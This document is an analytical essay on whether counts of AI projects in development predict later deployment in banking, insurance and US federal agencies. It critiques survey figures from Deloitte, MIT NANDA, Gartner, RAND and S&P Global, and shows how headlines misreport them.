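# Development pipelines as a guide to future AI deployment in banking, insurance and other regulated sectors

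## What pipeline figures count and why forecasters use them

The development pipeline of an organisation or sector is all the AI projects it has planned or started but not yet put into production, meaning routine use. The pipeline share is the pipeline as a percentage of all AI projects reported at one date, and it is often more than half. When FINMA (2025), the Swiss financial supervisor, surveyed around 400 banks, insurers and other financial institutions, the average respondent had about five AI applications in use and nine in development, a pipeline share of about 64%. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), nearly 60% of the entries with a known stage in the US government's 2025 public inventory of AI uses at federal agencies were still in pilot or earlier.

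Suppose, then, that half of a sector's AI projects are in development today. What follows about use in two years?

Forecasters like these figures because most other adoption data, such as the number of tools in use today, reflect decisions that firms made some time ago, while the pipeline seems to contain decisions whose results nobody has seen yet. Brookings took the 60% as a sign that federal AI was still in a "rapid growth phase". EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, noted in its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) that most insurers were still only testing the technology, and saw in this "significant potential for future growth". Both readings assume that a decent number of pipeline projects will go into use within a reasonable time, which is a safe assumption in some fields.

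### Building permits, a pipeline that works

A leading indicator is a measure that tends to change before the thing a forecaster wants to predict. Building permits are a standard example. In most of the United States a builder needs a permit before starting construction, so a rise in permits comes before a rise in finished homes.

Forecasters trust building permits because everyone agrees on what the stages of construction are. *Housing Starts and Building Permits*, a guide from the US National Association of Home Builders, defines a single-family home as started when excavation for its footings or foundation has begun, which an outsider can check by looking at the site. The delay between permit and start is also short and well known. Nearly half of single-family homes start in the month of the permit, and more than 90% start within two months.

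Statisticians also know how many permits come to nothing. Census Bureau's *Relationship Between Building Permits, Housing Starts, and Housing Completions* put the loss between 1999 and 2004 at about 1.5% of permits before construction began and about 0.5% of units after it. They know this because Census staff interview the builders who took out a sample of permits and ask when work started and finished. The Bureau even publishes monthly tables, Census Bureau's *Starts Rates*, that give the fraction of each month's authorised homes on which builders broke ground in a particular month. In the vocabulary of AI projects this is a conversion rate: the share of projects at one stage that reach a later one within a stated time. (For AI the later stage that matters is production.)

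Permits are an imperfect guide. The Census Bureau's *New Residential Construction Data Relationships between Permits, Starts, and Completions* puts 2022 starts of apartment buildings and other multifamily housing 20.6% below permits and warns that abandonment varies with the economy. But a forecaster can look up how large the gap was and what caused it. For AI projects in a bank or a ministry, definitions vary by source, and hardly anyone publishes how long projects are delayed or how many are abandoned.

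### One project from plan to retirement

A motor insurer might want a tool that reads incoming claims, proposes a payment for the simple ones and sends the rest to a human handler. This would be one use case, meaning one application of AI to one task. Most detailed surveys count use cases.

At the planning stage, the claims department writes a business case and looks for a budget and a project owner. Many ideas stop here because another department's proposal wins the money. Timing is a particular problem for public bodies. US agencies begin budgeting a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, as Brookings pointed out, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then.

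The next stage is a proof of concept, a small test of whether the idea works at all, usually away from real customers. For example, two analysts might run a model over 5,000 closed claims and compare its proposed payments with what the handlers paid. The test may fail because the model misreads repair invoices. Even if it succeeds, the project may stop there because connecting the model to a thirty-year-old claims system would cost ten times as much as the test.

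Then the insurer runs a pilot, a limited trial in real or near-real conditions before it decides on full use. For three months, handlers in one regional office see the tool's proposals and make the final decisions themselves. They may ignore the tool, or save too little time to justify the expense. A better product may come on the market in the meantime, a risk that Brookings also raised for government pilots. An unsure manager can keep extending the pilot by another quarter, and a survey taken during any extension will count it as one live project in the pipeline.

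The project then needs approval, which involves reviews by the risk, legal and compliance teams and sometimes a discussion with the regulator. It can wait in a queue, or fail because nobody can explain to a claimant why the tool proposed a low payout.

In production, the tool routinely handles claims, though sources differ on how widely it must be used to count as being in production. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House budget office's instructions for the federal inventory, treats a use case as deployed once an agency is actively authorising it or using it, so a tool with a valid authorisation and almost no users counts as deployed.

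Retirement is the last stage, when the insurer switches the tool off because it costs too much or has been replaced. Retirements and cancellations before deployment together make up attrition, which is poorly recorded. Under OMB's rules, an agency lists a discontinued use as retired in the next inventory and may then drop it. A project that begins and ends between two annual inventories does not have to appear.

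Different authorities can also classify the same claims tool differently. OMB has a single pre-deployment stage for everything in development or acquisition, so a proof of concept would normally count as part of the pipeline. EIOPA reported that nearly two-thirds of insurers were "actively using" generative AI and that most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Both of EIOPA's findings can be true only if an insurer with nothing beyond a proof of concept can count as a user.

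### Stock and flow

A pipeline figure is the number of projects at a given stage on one date (a stock), while deployment is the number of projects that move into production over a period (a flow). The two can diverge widely.

Suppose two hypothetical sectors each have 50 projects in production and 50 in the pipeline on the day of the survey, so each has a pipeline share of 50%. For simplicity, this example assumes that no project is retired after deployment.

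| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| In production on the survey date | 50 | 50 |
| In the pipeline on the survey date | 50 | 50 |
| New projects each year | 50 | 10 |
| Average time in the pipeline | 1 year | 5 years |
| Projects reaching production each year | 40 | 2 |
| Projects cancelled each year | 10 | 8 |
| In production two years later | 130 | 54 |

The pipelines are the same size because, when projects enter and leave at the same rate, the number in the pipeline equals the number of new projects a year multiplied by the average number of years each one stays. Fifty new projects a year that each stay one year produce a pipeline of 50, as do ten a year that each stay five years. A forecaster who has only the survey cannot tell the sectors apart, even though one will soon have more than twice as much AI in use as the other.

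The problem is worse for a forecaster who watches the pipeline share, because that share can rise when deployment slows. Suppose sector A's approval teams become overloaded, and for one year only half as many projects as usual reach production or are cancelled, while 50 new ones arrive as before. The sector ends the year with 70 projects in production and 75 in the pipeline, a share of 52%. In a normal year it would have ended with 90 in production and 50 in the pipeline, a share of 36%.

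Something similar happened in American housing in 2022, when builders completed 10.5% fewer homes than they started, and 32.7% fewer in multifamily buildings. Census Bureau figures show that almost the whole gap came from a rise in the number of homes still under construction. Someone who saw only the totals for starts and completions might have concluded that builders had abandoned the missing homes. The Bureau could tell the difference because it also counts homes under construction, whereas AI surveys mostly count the projects that exist at a given time, not how many start or finish.

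### Who does the counting, and in what unit

Pipeline figures for regulated sectors come from four kinds of source. A sector counts as regulated here if a public authority decides who may operate in it, or sets binding rules for how its members treat people and money, and can enforce those rules. Banks and insurers qualify because they are licensed and supervised, and public agencies qualify because they must follow statutes and central instructions such as OMB's.

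Supervisors' surveys have the best coverage of finance because supervisors already know which firms they regulate. They tend to report some figures as shares of firms and others as shares of use cases. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI and a further 10% planned to within three years. It also found that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17% of use cases. Two years later, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that the share of firms using AI had reached 86%. That share can't rise much further, even if the number of projects inside each firm doubles.

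Counts of firms using AI can also include firms that have not yet deployed it, and this is easy to miss. FINMA's headline was that half of Swiss institutions use AI, but that half includes institutions that only had their first applications in development. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 65% of insurers in the European survey had "implemented" generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years, but most of the applications were proofs of concept. Some supervisors, however, ask about individual uses. The life insurance survey by NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, reports the level of deployment separately for uses such as automated approval or denial.

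Government registers list use cases one by one, which makes them the most useful source for following individual projects, but their totals depend heavily on the reporting rules. For fiscal year 2022, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies, of which only about 200 were in use. It also found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories. By 2025 the register had grown to about 3,600 entries. Part of that growth was real, but NASA went from 18 entries to 425 with no major change in its actual use of AI, a spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The agency had begun to list research and development projects, and it says most of its AI systems remain in research or discovery. NASA's entries now make up about 12% of the federal register.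 Most of them are probably far from deployment, and many describe existing work that had not been listed before.

Another OMB rule lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial software collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and generating code. Staff presumably use most of these tools already, so leaving them out of the individual entries also understates the number of deployed uses and overstates the pipeline's share.

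Projects are also hard to follow through the register from year to year. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) found that the 2023 edition let agencies describe stages in their own words, that the 2024 file had no project identifiers, and that 704 entries in 2025 also lacked them. To compare the years, they had to group the changing labels into four stages (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired) and match entries by title and description, reviewing doubtful pairs by hand. They linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025. An unmatched entry may be a project that ended or one that was renamed.

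Consultancies and technology vendors mostly survey people, so they count answers rather than projects. EY's finding that 46% of Swiss financial institutions see high potential for AI in legal risk and compliance, for example, measures opinion and doesn't count projects. Vendors also sell the technology whose popularity they measure. University surveys can also use units that don't suit pipeline counts. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions, and reports its most common uses "at pilot stage or beyond", with process automation at 79%. Because that figure combines pilots and production, nobody can work out a pipeline from it.

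Firms have no common definition for what they count in annual reports and investor presentations. A bank that announces several hundred use cases may be counting finished systems, ideas from a staff workshop, or both.

The wording of a survey question can affect measured adoption more than a year or two of real change. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites a study of American firms in which 7% said they used AI to produce goods or services, while 17% said they used it in any business function. Castellacci argues that researchers should count applications instead of firms, since one firm may have many applications of different kinds. This argument is persuasive for pipeline figures because projects, rather than firms, move from pilot to production.

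Forecasters can take three views of a pipeline figure. In a sector with 100 projects, 50 of them in production, someone who treats the pipeline as a signal expects most of the other 50 to be in use before long and forecasts close to 100. Someone who treats it as noise thinks firms start pilots for reasons that have little to do with deploying them, and prefers to extrapolate from the 50 projects already in use. Someone who takes the third view discounts the pipeline, multiplying the 50 projects not yet in production by a conversion rate taken from comparable projects. If a third of such projects reach production within two years, the forecast is about 67, before adding projects that start after the survey and subtracting those that are retired.

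## The case that a full pipeline foretells deployment

Anyone who expects most of a sector's unfinished projects to go into use is assuming that firms screen ideas before spending money on them, that they get better at finishing projects as they do more of them, and that many of their projects involve tasks other firms have already handed to AI. If that is right, a forecaster can learn a good deal from a pipeline of 50 projects.

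### Selection and learning

The motor insurer's claims tool had to win its budget against other departments' ideas before its pilot, and surveys that count pilots leave out the ideas that lost. Even a crude screen like this can greatly raise the share of projects that work. Suppose an insurer considers 100 ideas, 30 of which would work in production, and funds 30% of those that would work and 10% of those that wouldn't. It would start nine projects that work and seven that don't, a success rate of about 56%, compared with 30% for the original list.

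Those numbers are invented, but firms do reject ideas. In a mid-2024 survey of 2,770 directors and executives by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, 55% said their organisations had avoided certain uses of generative AI because of problems with data (*State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, 2024). Firms are also slow to abandon what they have started. In the next wave of the survey, 76% said their organisations would wait at least a year before cutting investment in a generative AI initiative that was missing its targets (*State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, 2025). That would give a claims tool, for example, time to recover from a bad quarter.

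Firms can also reuse what they learn and build in earlier projects. The insurer's first project funds a connection to the old claims system, a procedure for validating models and some staff who know how to monitor them, all of which a later tool for flagging suspicious repair invoices can use. In 2024 Deloitte recommended planning for this kind of reuse through shared platforms and central teams of experts, and 75% of its respondents had already increased spending on data management because of generative AI. If each project makes the next one cheaper to finish, a conversion rate from two years ago will understate how much of today's pipeline is deployed.

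### Pilots that do reach scale

Pilots are also more likely to lead to deployment in some tasks than in others. For its *Executive Survey*, the management consultancy Bain polled between 184 and 199 executives at a time from late 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. In the last wave, 40% of pilots in software development were moving to scale, compared with 32% in customer service and between a fifth and a third in sales, marketing and general office work.

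Software development is a plausible leader because programmers can test code before any customer depends on it. Firms also already had experience with AI there, as 73% of the executives said their companies used it, up from 66% a year earlier.

Bain uses these figures to rebut what it calls the "popular misconception" that AI stays in the pilot stage, and adds that the share of pilots reaching production at scale was rising in most categories. Among companies making meaningful use of generative AI, the technology met or exceeded expectations in about 80% of cases. About a third of the executives who were disappointed said it had worked in the pilot but then failed to scale.

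Bain's survey refutes the claim that AI never leaves the pilot stage, but it gives much less support to the expectation that most pilots will succeed, because even in the best category 60% had not scaled. Bain also sets no time limit, so that 60% could include both pilots abandoned in 2024 and pilots begun a month before the survey. With about 200 respondents, a figure like 40% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way even if Bain had drawn its executives at random.

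### Deloitte's quarter and half

Forecasters tend to turn to Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) for a larger sample and for firms' own expectations. In August and September 2025, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 people, from directors up to board members, in 24 countries and six industries. It asked them to estimate the share of their AI experiments, such as pilots and test cases, that had moved into production. A quarter put it at 40% or more, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months.

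Banks and insurers look much the same. Of the 573 financial services respondents covered in Deloitte's *State of AI in the Financial Services Industry* (2026), 24% had moved 40% or more of their experiments into production, and 53% expected to reach that level within three to six months. Technology, media and telecommunications companies were well ahead, at 38% and 66%, while life sciences and health care companies were at 28% and 57%.

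Forecasters who trust pipelines would find strong support in Deloitte's survey. The respondents all worked on their companies' AI projects, and they expected the number of firms past the 40% mark to more than double within six months. Deloitte took this to show that "the pathway to value is clear and achievable".

The sample is favourable, however, because Deloitte only admitted organisations with at least one AI system in daily use. A bank that had run ten pilots and abandoned them all could not take part. In FINMA's Swiss survey, by contrast, about half the institutions did not use AI.

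### How a quarter of firms became a quarter of pilots

Deloitte's press release (2026) reported that 25% of respondents had moved 40% or more of their pilots into production. By September 2026, The News International had misreported this share of respondents as a share of pilots in the headline *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026). The article itself gave roughly the right measure, then concluded that most AI investment was stuck in "permanent pilot hell".

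The 25% is a share of firms, but the headline treats it as a share of pilots. Suppose a sector has four firms with ten pilots each, and only one firm has moved at least 40% of its pilots into production. Deloitte would report 25% for this sector, but the share of pilots in use could vary widely. If that firm had moved four pilots and the others none, 4 of the 40 pilots, or 10%, would be in use. If it had moved all ten and the others three each, the total would be 19 of 40, or almost half.

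If the headline's 25% is used as a conversion rate, a pipeline of 50 projects would produce about 12 deployments, but the same survey result is also compatible with 5 or 24.

The headline also treats an interim figure as final. Deloitte asked about deployment "to date", so the experiments not yet in production included some that firms had only just begun. Quinn avoided the first mistake in *New Deloitte Study Finds Businesses Stuck on AI’s “Untapped Edge”* by writing that a quarter of firms had moved at least 40% of their pilots into production.

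### Whether the jump came

Deloitte asked similar questions in earlier waves, which makes it possible to check how such expectations turn out.

| When Deloitte asked | Respondents | Subject | Firms with 40% or more in production | Firms expecting 40% or more within three to six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2024 | 2,770 | Generative AI | At most 32% | – |
| July–September 2024 | 2,773 | Generative AI | – | About 31% |
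| August–September 2025 | 3,235 | All AI | 25% | 54% |

The top row comes from Deloitte's finding that 68% of respondents had moved 30% or fewer of their generative AI experiments into production, which leaves at most 32% above that level. In the next survey wave, Deloitte asked respondents what share of their current experiments they expected to scale fully in the coming three to six months. About 31% answered 40% or more, and the average answer works out to roughly 30%.

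If those expectations had come true, at least 31% of firms would have passed the 40% mark by early 2025. Around a year after the question was asked, only 25% had.

Deloitte did not survey the same people each time, and the 2025 wave covered more countries, so part of the gap may come from the sample. But the 2025 figure was lower despite two other differences that should have raised it. The 2025 survey covered all AI, including older systems that firms had had years to finish, and it asked about moving experiments into production, which is easier than scaling them fully.

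Someone who still trusts the pipeline can reasonably argue that the share of firms past Deloitte's 40% mark, like a pipeline share, can mislead about growth. If a firm with four of its ten experiments in production starts ten more and moves another three into production, it has seven out of 20, or 35%. It drops out of Deloitte's leading group even though it has 75% more AI in use. This argument allows for growth in deployment, but the respondents were predicting the share itself, and they were wrong.

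The doubling expected in 2025 should have happened by March 2026 at the latest, but it remains unconfirmed. Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, which reports a newer survey of 3,500 senior leaders, does not suggest a sudden doubling. Only 25% of the leaders said they were deeply transforming their business, down from 34% in the previous report. But 81% of companies reported faster decisions and execution, the lead finding in Deloitte's press release, *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026). These figures do not measure pilots directly. A bank could put 40 small tools into production without transforming anything, so the drop from 34% to 25% is weak evidence against a doubling.

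A stronger reason for doubt is that the respondents' answers are hard to reconcile. In the financial services edition, Deloitte reports that most respondents expected to need more than a year to resolve the main challenges in their priority AI projects, yet 53% expected to pass the 40% mark within six months. Both expectations could be right if firms planned to finish the easy projects first and leave the important ones for later, but then the new deployments would matter less than their number suggests.

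Top executives were also more optimistic than those below them. In Deloitte's late-2024 wave, 47% of top executives thought overcoming the barriers to scaling would take a year or more, compared with 60% of respondents below that level. Deloitte did not survey the people who connect models to claims systems, who rank below both groups.

### Where selection is weak

These results suggest that firms screen projects less strictly at the start than the argument requires. Deloitte's explanation is that a small team can run a pilot in a few months on cleaned-up data, isolated from the firm's other systems, whereas production needs integration, security reviews, compliance checks and continuous maintenance. A project expected to take three months can take 18. Because pilots are cheap and managers cannot reliably tell which ones will pay off, many firms keep funding new pilots and postpone the harder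 work of scaling the successful ones.

So the expensive decision often comes after the pilot. If the insurer in the invented example above barely screened ideas before they entered its pipeline, the pipeline would be no better than the original list of 100. Such weak screening is more likely for proofs of concept, which cost little, than for projects whose sponsors have already paid to connect them to a core system. The selection argument is therefore much stronger for projects awaiting final approval than for the pipeline as a whole.

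In banking and insurance the later costs are especially high. Tools for credit decisions, pricing or fraud detection have to work with old core systems, often in near real time, and pass model validation and audit. Deloitte points out that models that do well on historical data can get worse when customers change their behaviour or fraudsters adapt.

The learning argument has a similar weakness, because some of what firms learn goes out of date. One head of AI strategy told Deloitte that many organisations had built their infrastructure and governance for traditional AI before large language models "upended" those efforts, and estimated that 80–90% of new use cases are now generative. The financial services respondents felt better prepared than a year earlier on strategy and on risk and governance, but slightly less prepared on technical infrastructure and talent, the capabilities that should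 carry over from one project to the next. Only 38% and 19% respectively called themselves highly prepared in those two areas.

Deloitte's and Bain's conclusions deserve some suspicion because both firms sell advice on AI. *Turn AI adoption into AI advantage*, a Deloitte brochure on AI platforms that also carries Google Cloud's branding, uses the 25% and 54% figures to introduce its pitch. A company with many unfinished pilots and high hopes of finishing them soon is an ideal client for a consultancy. This is no reason to think that either firm altered its numbers. But Deloitte called the path to production clear and achievable based on its respondents' hopes, even though similar hopes in its own survey wave a year earlier had fallen short.

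More recent figures from McKinsey support the pipeline view for large firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Coding was again ahead of most uses, with 31% of the larger organisations scaling coding agents, compared with about two in ten overall. These figures justify assuming a higher conversion rate for 50 projects at large banks, many of them coding tools, than for 50 spread across small insurers.

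## The case that most pilots lead nowhere

Sceptics doubt that firms screen their pilots much. A pilot is cheap, and its sponsor can mention it to the board, the press and job applicants on the day it starts, long before anyone knows whether it works. Nobody earns credit for ending one. The manager behind the motor insurer's trial would have to admit a mistake to stop it, and the vendor would rather extend it than lose a customer. If most pilots continue for reasons like these, the size of a pipeline mainly measures managers' enthusiasm for AI.

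Some firms seem to collect AI projects faster than they can evaluate them. ModelOp, which sells software for overseeing AI, surveyed 100 senior leaders for its *2026 AI Governance Benchmark Report*. It found that 67% of enterprises had between 101 and 250 proposed use cases, and two-thirds had no automated way of measuring the return on AI. *Why 95% of AI pilots fail*, by Kainos, an IT company with clients in finance, describes pilots that drift into a "still evaluating" state until someone archives the Teams channel.

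Firms can also rename a project without changing it. In early 2026 executives noticeably stopped saying "pilot", as Florez (2026) reported in *New data shows enterprise executives are strategically rebranding AI pilots in 2026*, but carried on experimenting under other names. A survey that relies on firms' own labels could count some of those experiments as deployed.

### The percentages that sceptics quote

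Anecdotes cannot show how common it is for pilots to lead nowhere, so sceptics rely on a few well-known percentages. The most famous comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, which reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The technology research firm Gartner (2024) forecast that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. Gartner (2025) then forecast that they would cancel over 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reported that 42% of companies were abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production. People who claim that over 80% of AI projects fail usually cite *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), by the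 American policy research organisation RAND.

| | Figure | Share of what | Outcome | Time window | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT NANDA | 95% | Organisations | No measurable effect on profit | About six months | 300+ public initiatives, interviews at 52 organisations, survey of 153 leaders |
| Gartner, generative AI | At least 30% | Generative AI projects | Abandoned after proof of concept | To the end of 2025 | Forecast |
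| Gartner, AI agents | Over 40% | Agent projects | Cancelled | To the end of 2027 | Forecast |
| S&P Global | 42% | Companies with AI in production or proof of concept | Most proofs of concept abandoned before production | None | Survey of 1,006 people, late 2024 |
| RAND | Over 80% | AI projects | "Failure" | None | Other people's estimates |

Only MIT NANDA and S&P Global published outcome data of their own, and they measured different outcomes. A firm can put all its pilots into production and still be among the 95% that MIT NANDA reported as getting no return.

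### Firms with no profit to show

MIT's team examined more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, according to the trade site PPC Land. These samples are small for such a precise claim, since 5% of 52 organisations is two or three and 5% of 153 leaders is about eight.

The team also applied the percentage to two different things. They open the report by giving 95% as the share of organisations with zero return. But in a passage quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), they write that "just 5% of integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value. An organisation with ten pilots, one of them very profitable, is one success if you count organisations, but one success and nine failures if you count pilots.

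The podcast host Robert Wiblin found a bigger problem in the report. About 80% of the surveyed companies had never piloted a custom AI tool, and a quarter of those that ran pilots reported success within six months. Out of every 100 companies, then, about 20 ran a pilot and five succeeded, so most of the 95 counted as failures never ran one. A forecaster who wants a conversion rate should leave out the companies that ran no pilot, which gives 25% instead of 5%.

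Even the 25% is probably too low for predicting deployment. MIT's six-month window is short. RAND advises leaders, before they start an AI project, to commit each team to one problem for at least a year, and a team that did so would be at most halfway through when the window closed. Wiblin also calls the researchers' bar for success extremely high. A claims tool that saves an insurer €300,000 a year may be well worth running, but the saving would not be noticeable in the accounts of a company with €2 billion in costs.

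The 95% figure also covers only formal investments in AI. Fortune (2025) reported from the same study that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. Wiblin misreported the first figure as over 90% of staff. Personal use never passes through a pipeline, so a pipeline figure would miss it however carefully a forecaster discounted that figure.

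People who repeat MIT's finding often leave out its profit test. A contributor to Dataquest's *Pilot or Paradox*, writing partly about banking and insurance, interpreted the finding as only 5% of AI pilots reaching production. Kainos suggested applying the 95% figure to financial services and insurance, though MIT's sample was not limited to those sectors. A forecaster who believed either of them would expect two or three deployments from a pipeline of 50.

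### Forecasts and second-hand figures

Gartner gave no basis for its 30% forecast. Its press release cites a late-2023 survey of 822 business leaders, but they reported benefits, including an average revenue increase of 15.8% and cost savings of 15.2%. At least one news story still attributed the forecast to that survey.

Gartner forecast in 2024 that at least 30% of generative AI projects would be abandoned after proof of concept by the end of last year. Its *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* now puts the share at 50% or more. If that is a measurement, the forecast was right, though any share from 30% up would have satisfied it. But there is some reason to doubt that it is a measurement. Gartner attributes the abandonments to poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, escalating costs or unclear business value, the same four reasons, in the same words and order, that it gave in the 2024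 forecast. Companies explaining why they had stopped their projects would be unlikely to reproduce that list exactly, so the 50% may simply be a revised estimate.

Gartner's forecast about AI agents has another year to run. The evidence published with it was a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested in agents. Nineteen per cent said significantly and 42% conservatively. The poll did not cover cancellations. It is also unclear which projects the 40% is a share of. Gartner thinks that many vendors relabel chatbots and older automation as agents, and that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors are real, so a cancelled chatbot sold as an agent may or may not count.

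Part of the reasoning is also out of date. Anushree Verma, a Gartner analyst, argued in June 2025 that most agent projects were "mostly driven by hype" and that the models of the time could not pursue complex business goals on their own. Agents have improved a great deal since then. S&P Global (2026) found that 18% of organisations investing in AI had integrated agents throughout the organisation and another 27% had adopted them in particular departments or projects. These figures don't refute the forecast, since firms may have cancelled many other agent projects. Gartner itself expected both cancellations and wider adoption, predicting in the same press release that a third of enterprise software applications would include agents by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024.

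Gartner's forecasts have a history of changing meaning as other people repeat them. In 2018 the firm predicted that 85% of AI projects through 2022 would deliver "erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. According to Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, numerous articles then reported that 85% of AI projects fail to deliver. But a biased credit model that a bank uses every day would fit Gartner's original prediction even though it is in production.

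RAND's 80% is weaker still, because RAND never measured it. Its researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail, and took the failure rate from existing estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presented the 80% as RAND's own result and changed a comparison with ordinary IT projects into one with technology startups. The German business site MyBusinessFuture has since given the figure as 80.3%, a precision that interviews with 65 people about causes could not have produced, and credited it to a RAND report of 2025 with a different title.

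The causes of failure are more useful to a forecaster than the failure rate. RAND's interviewees blamed leaders who were unprepared for the time and cost of cleaning data, engineers who chose technology for its own sake, inadequate infrastructure, and problems too difficult for current AI. Better models can remove the last cause, so failure rates from a few years ago may overstate the risk for some of today's projects. They help much less with data problems, such as an insurer's repair invoices being stored in three incompatible systems.

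### Firms that dropped most of their projects

S&P Global's survey deserves more attention than the others because it directly covered the step from proof of concept to production. Between 21 October and 25 November 2024, S&P Global surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior IT and business staff in North America and Europe. Respondents whose organisations had AI in production or in proof of concept estimated the percentage of their AI proofs of concept that were abandoned before production. The average estimate was 46%. The 42% figure is the share of companies that estimated more than half, up from 17% a year earlier.

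The 42% is the share of firms that abandoned most of their projects. Like the Deloitte figure that The News International misread, it counts firms past a threshold, and such shares can jump when very little has changed. If a quarter of all firms had gone from abandoning 45% of their projects to abandoning 55%, and the other firms' rates had stayed the same, the share would have risen from 17% to 42% while the average abandonment rate rose by only 2.5 points. The real change was probably larger, but the headline figures cannot show how much larger.

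The 46% figure is more useful for forecasting and much less pessimistic. If firms abandon 46% of their proofs of concept, up to 54% go into production, so a pipeline of 50 proofs of concept would produce up to 27 deployments. This estimate is uncertain because each answer is one employee's guess, the question had no time limit, and a firm with two projects counts as much as a firm with 200.

The dates cause confusion as well. S&P Global calls this its 2025 survey, although the fieldwork took place in late 2024 and Johnston (2025) published the main results in *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* in January 2025. This Week Health's *AI Project Failures Surge to 42% as Companies Struggle to Scale* then reported that 42% of companies were "expected to abandon their AI initiatives in 2025". This wording turned a survey answer about the present into a forecast and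 changed "most of their initiatives" to all of them.

Sceptics rarely mention that, in the same S&P Global report, the share of AI-investing organisations with generative AI in production rose from 41% to 60% in a year, well above the 47% that had expected to deploy it by then. Firms abandoned more projects but also deployed more AI, which can happen when they start more projects. For example, a bank that tests ten ideas and drops three ends up with seven tools. If it tests 30 the next year and drops half, it gets 15 more, even though its failure rate has risen from 30% to 50%.

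In its 2026 survey, S&P Global asked a more useful question: what had happened to the AI initiatives that organisations had launched in the previous 12 months? *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that 37% were live and delivering value. S&P Global's article on the energy sector reports that another 26% had been terminated. The remaining 37% were still in development, partly deployed, or live without delivering much. The final success rate could therefore range from 37%, if all of these undecided projects fail, to 74%, if they all succeed.

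The 26% failure rate for 2026 is not directly comparable with the earlier 46%. The 2026 question covers only a project's first year, and it counts projects that firms shut down after deployment, which made up 9 points of the 34% terminated in energy and utilities.

### Pilots in European customer service

The survey closest to regulated finance, *2026 State of AI in BFSI Contact Centers* (2026), comes from a vendor, boost.ai, working with Ciklum. In May and June 2026, the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed 200 people in eight European countries who were responsible for AI strategy in customer service in banking, financial services and insurance (BFSI). Of their organisations, 41% were running AI pilots with nothing in full production, 32% had AI live in only one channel, and 4% had what boost.ai calls a fully agentic, integrated service model.

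The other 23% presumably fall between those last two groups, with AI in several channels but less than full integration. If so, 59% of the organisations had AI in production somewhere in customer service. boost.ai's press release, *41% of BFSI Organisations Have AI Pilots That Have Never Reached Production* (2026), gave a bleaker impression by announcing that just 4% had reached "full scale". A bank that answers every web chat and phone call with a conventional chatbot could reasonably be said to use it at full scale without being agentic at all. boost.ai also promised that its webinar, *Why AI pilots fail to scale* (2026), would explain what was blocking "the other 96%", a group that includes every firm with AI live in one channel.

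Definitions of scale matter outside finance too. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people and found that only 22% of their organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. An insurer with a dozen AI tools in its claims department and none elsewhere would not meet that definition.

The 41% figure covers only customer service, so it could include a bank that has used fraud models for years. It also includes firms whose first pilot began a month before the survey, which is too recent to count as stalled. boost.ai sells AI for customer service and offers to move pilots into production, so a report about pilots that cannot get there is good advertising for the company. Even so, the figure shows that pilots without deployment are common in one part of European finance, though it does not show how many of them will fail.

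### Cancelled pilots and unprofitable tools

The sceptics' argument about incentives is hard to reconcile with their own statistics. If nothing forces managers to end a pilot, cancellations should be rare and pipelines should fill up with old trials. But S&P Global's respondents described firms that scrap nearly half their proofs of concept. Cancelled pilots leave the pipeline, so frequent cancellation makes the remaining count more trustworthy. To show that pipelines are full of stalled projects, sceptics would need to know how long the surviving pilots have been running, and firms rarely publish that.

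Cancelling a pilot early can also be good management. An executive named Hulbert told Channel Dive that successful pilots can take several attempts, and that it is sometimes right to scrap one and start again with what the team has learned. Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *Banks cancel more AI projects before deployment as scrutiny of returns increases* that an Infosys executive attributed a rise in cancellations at banks to stricter scrutiny before deployment.

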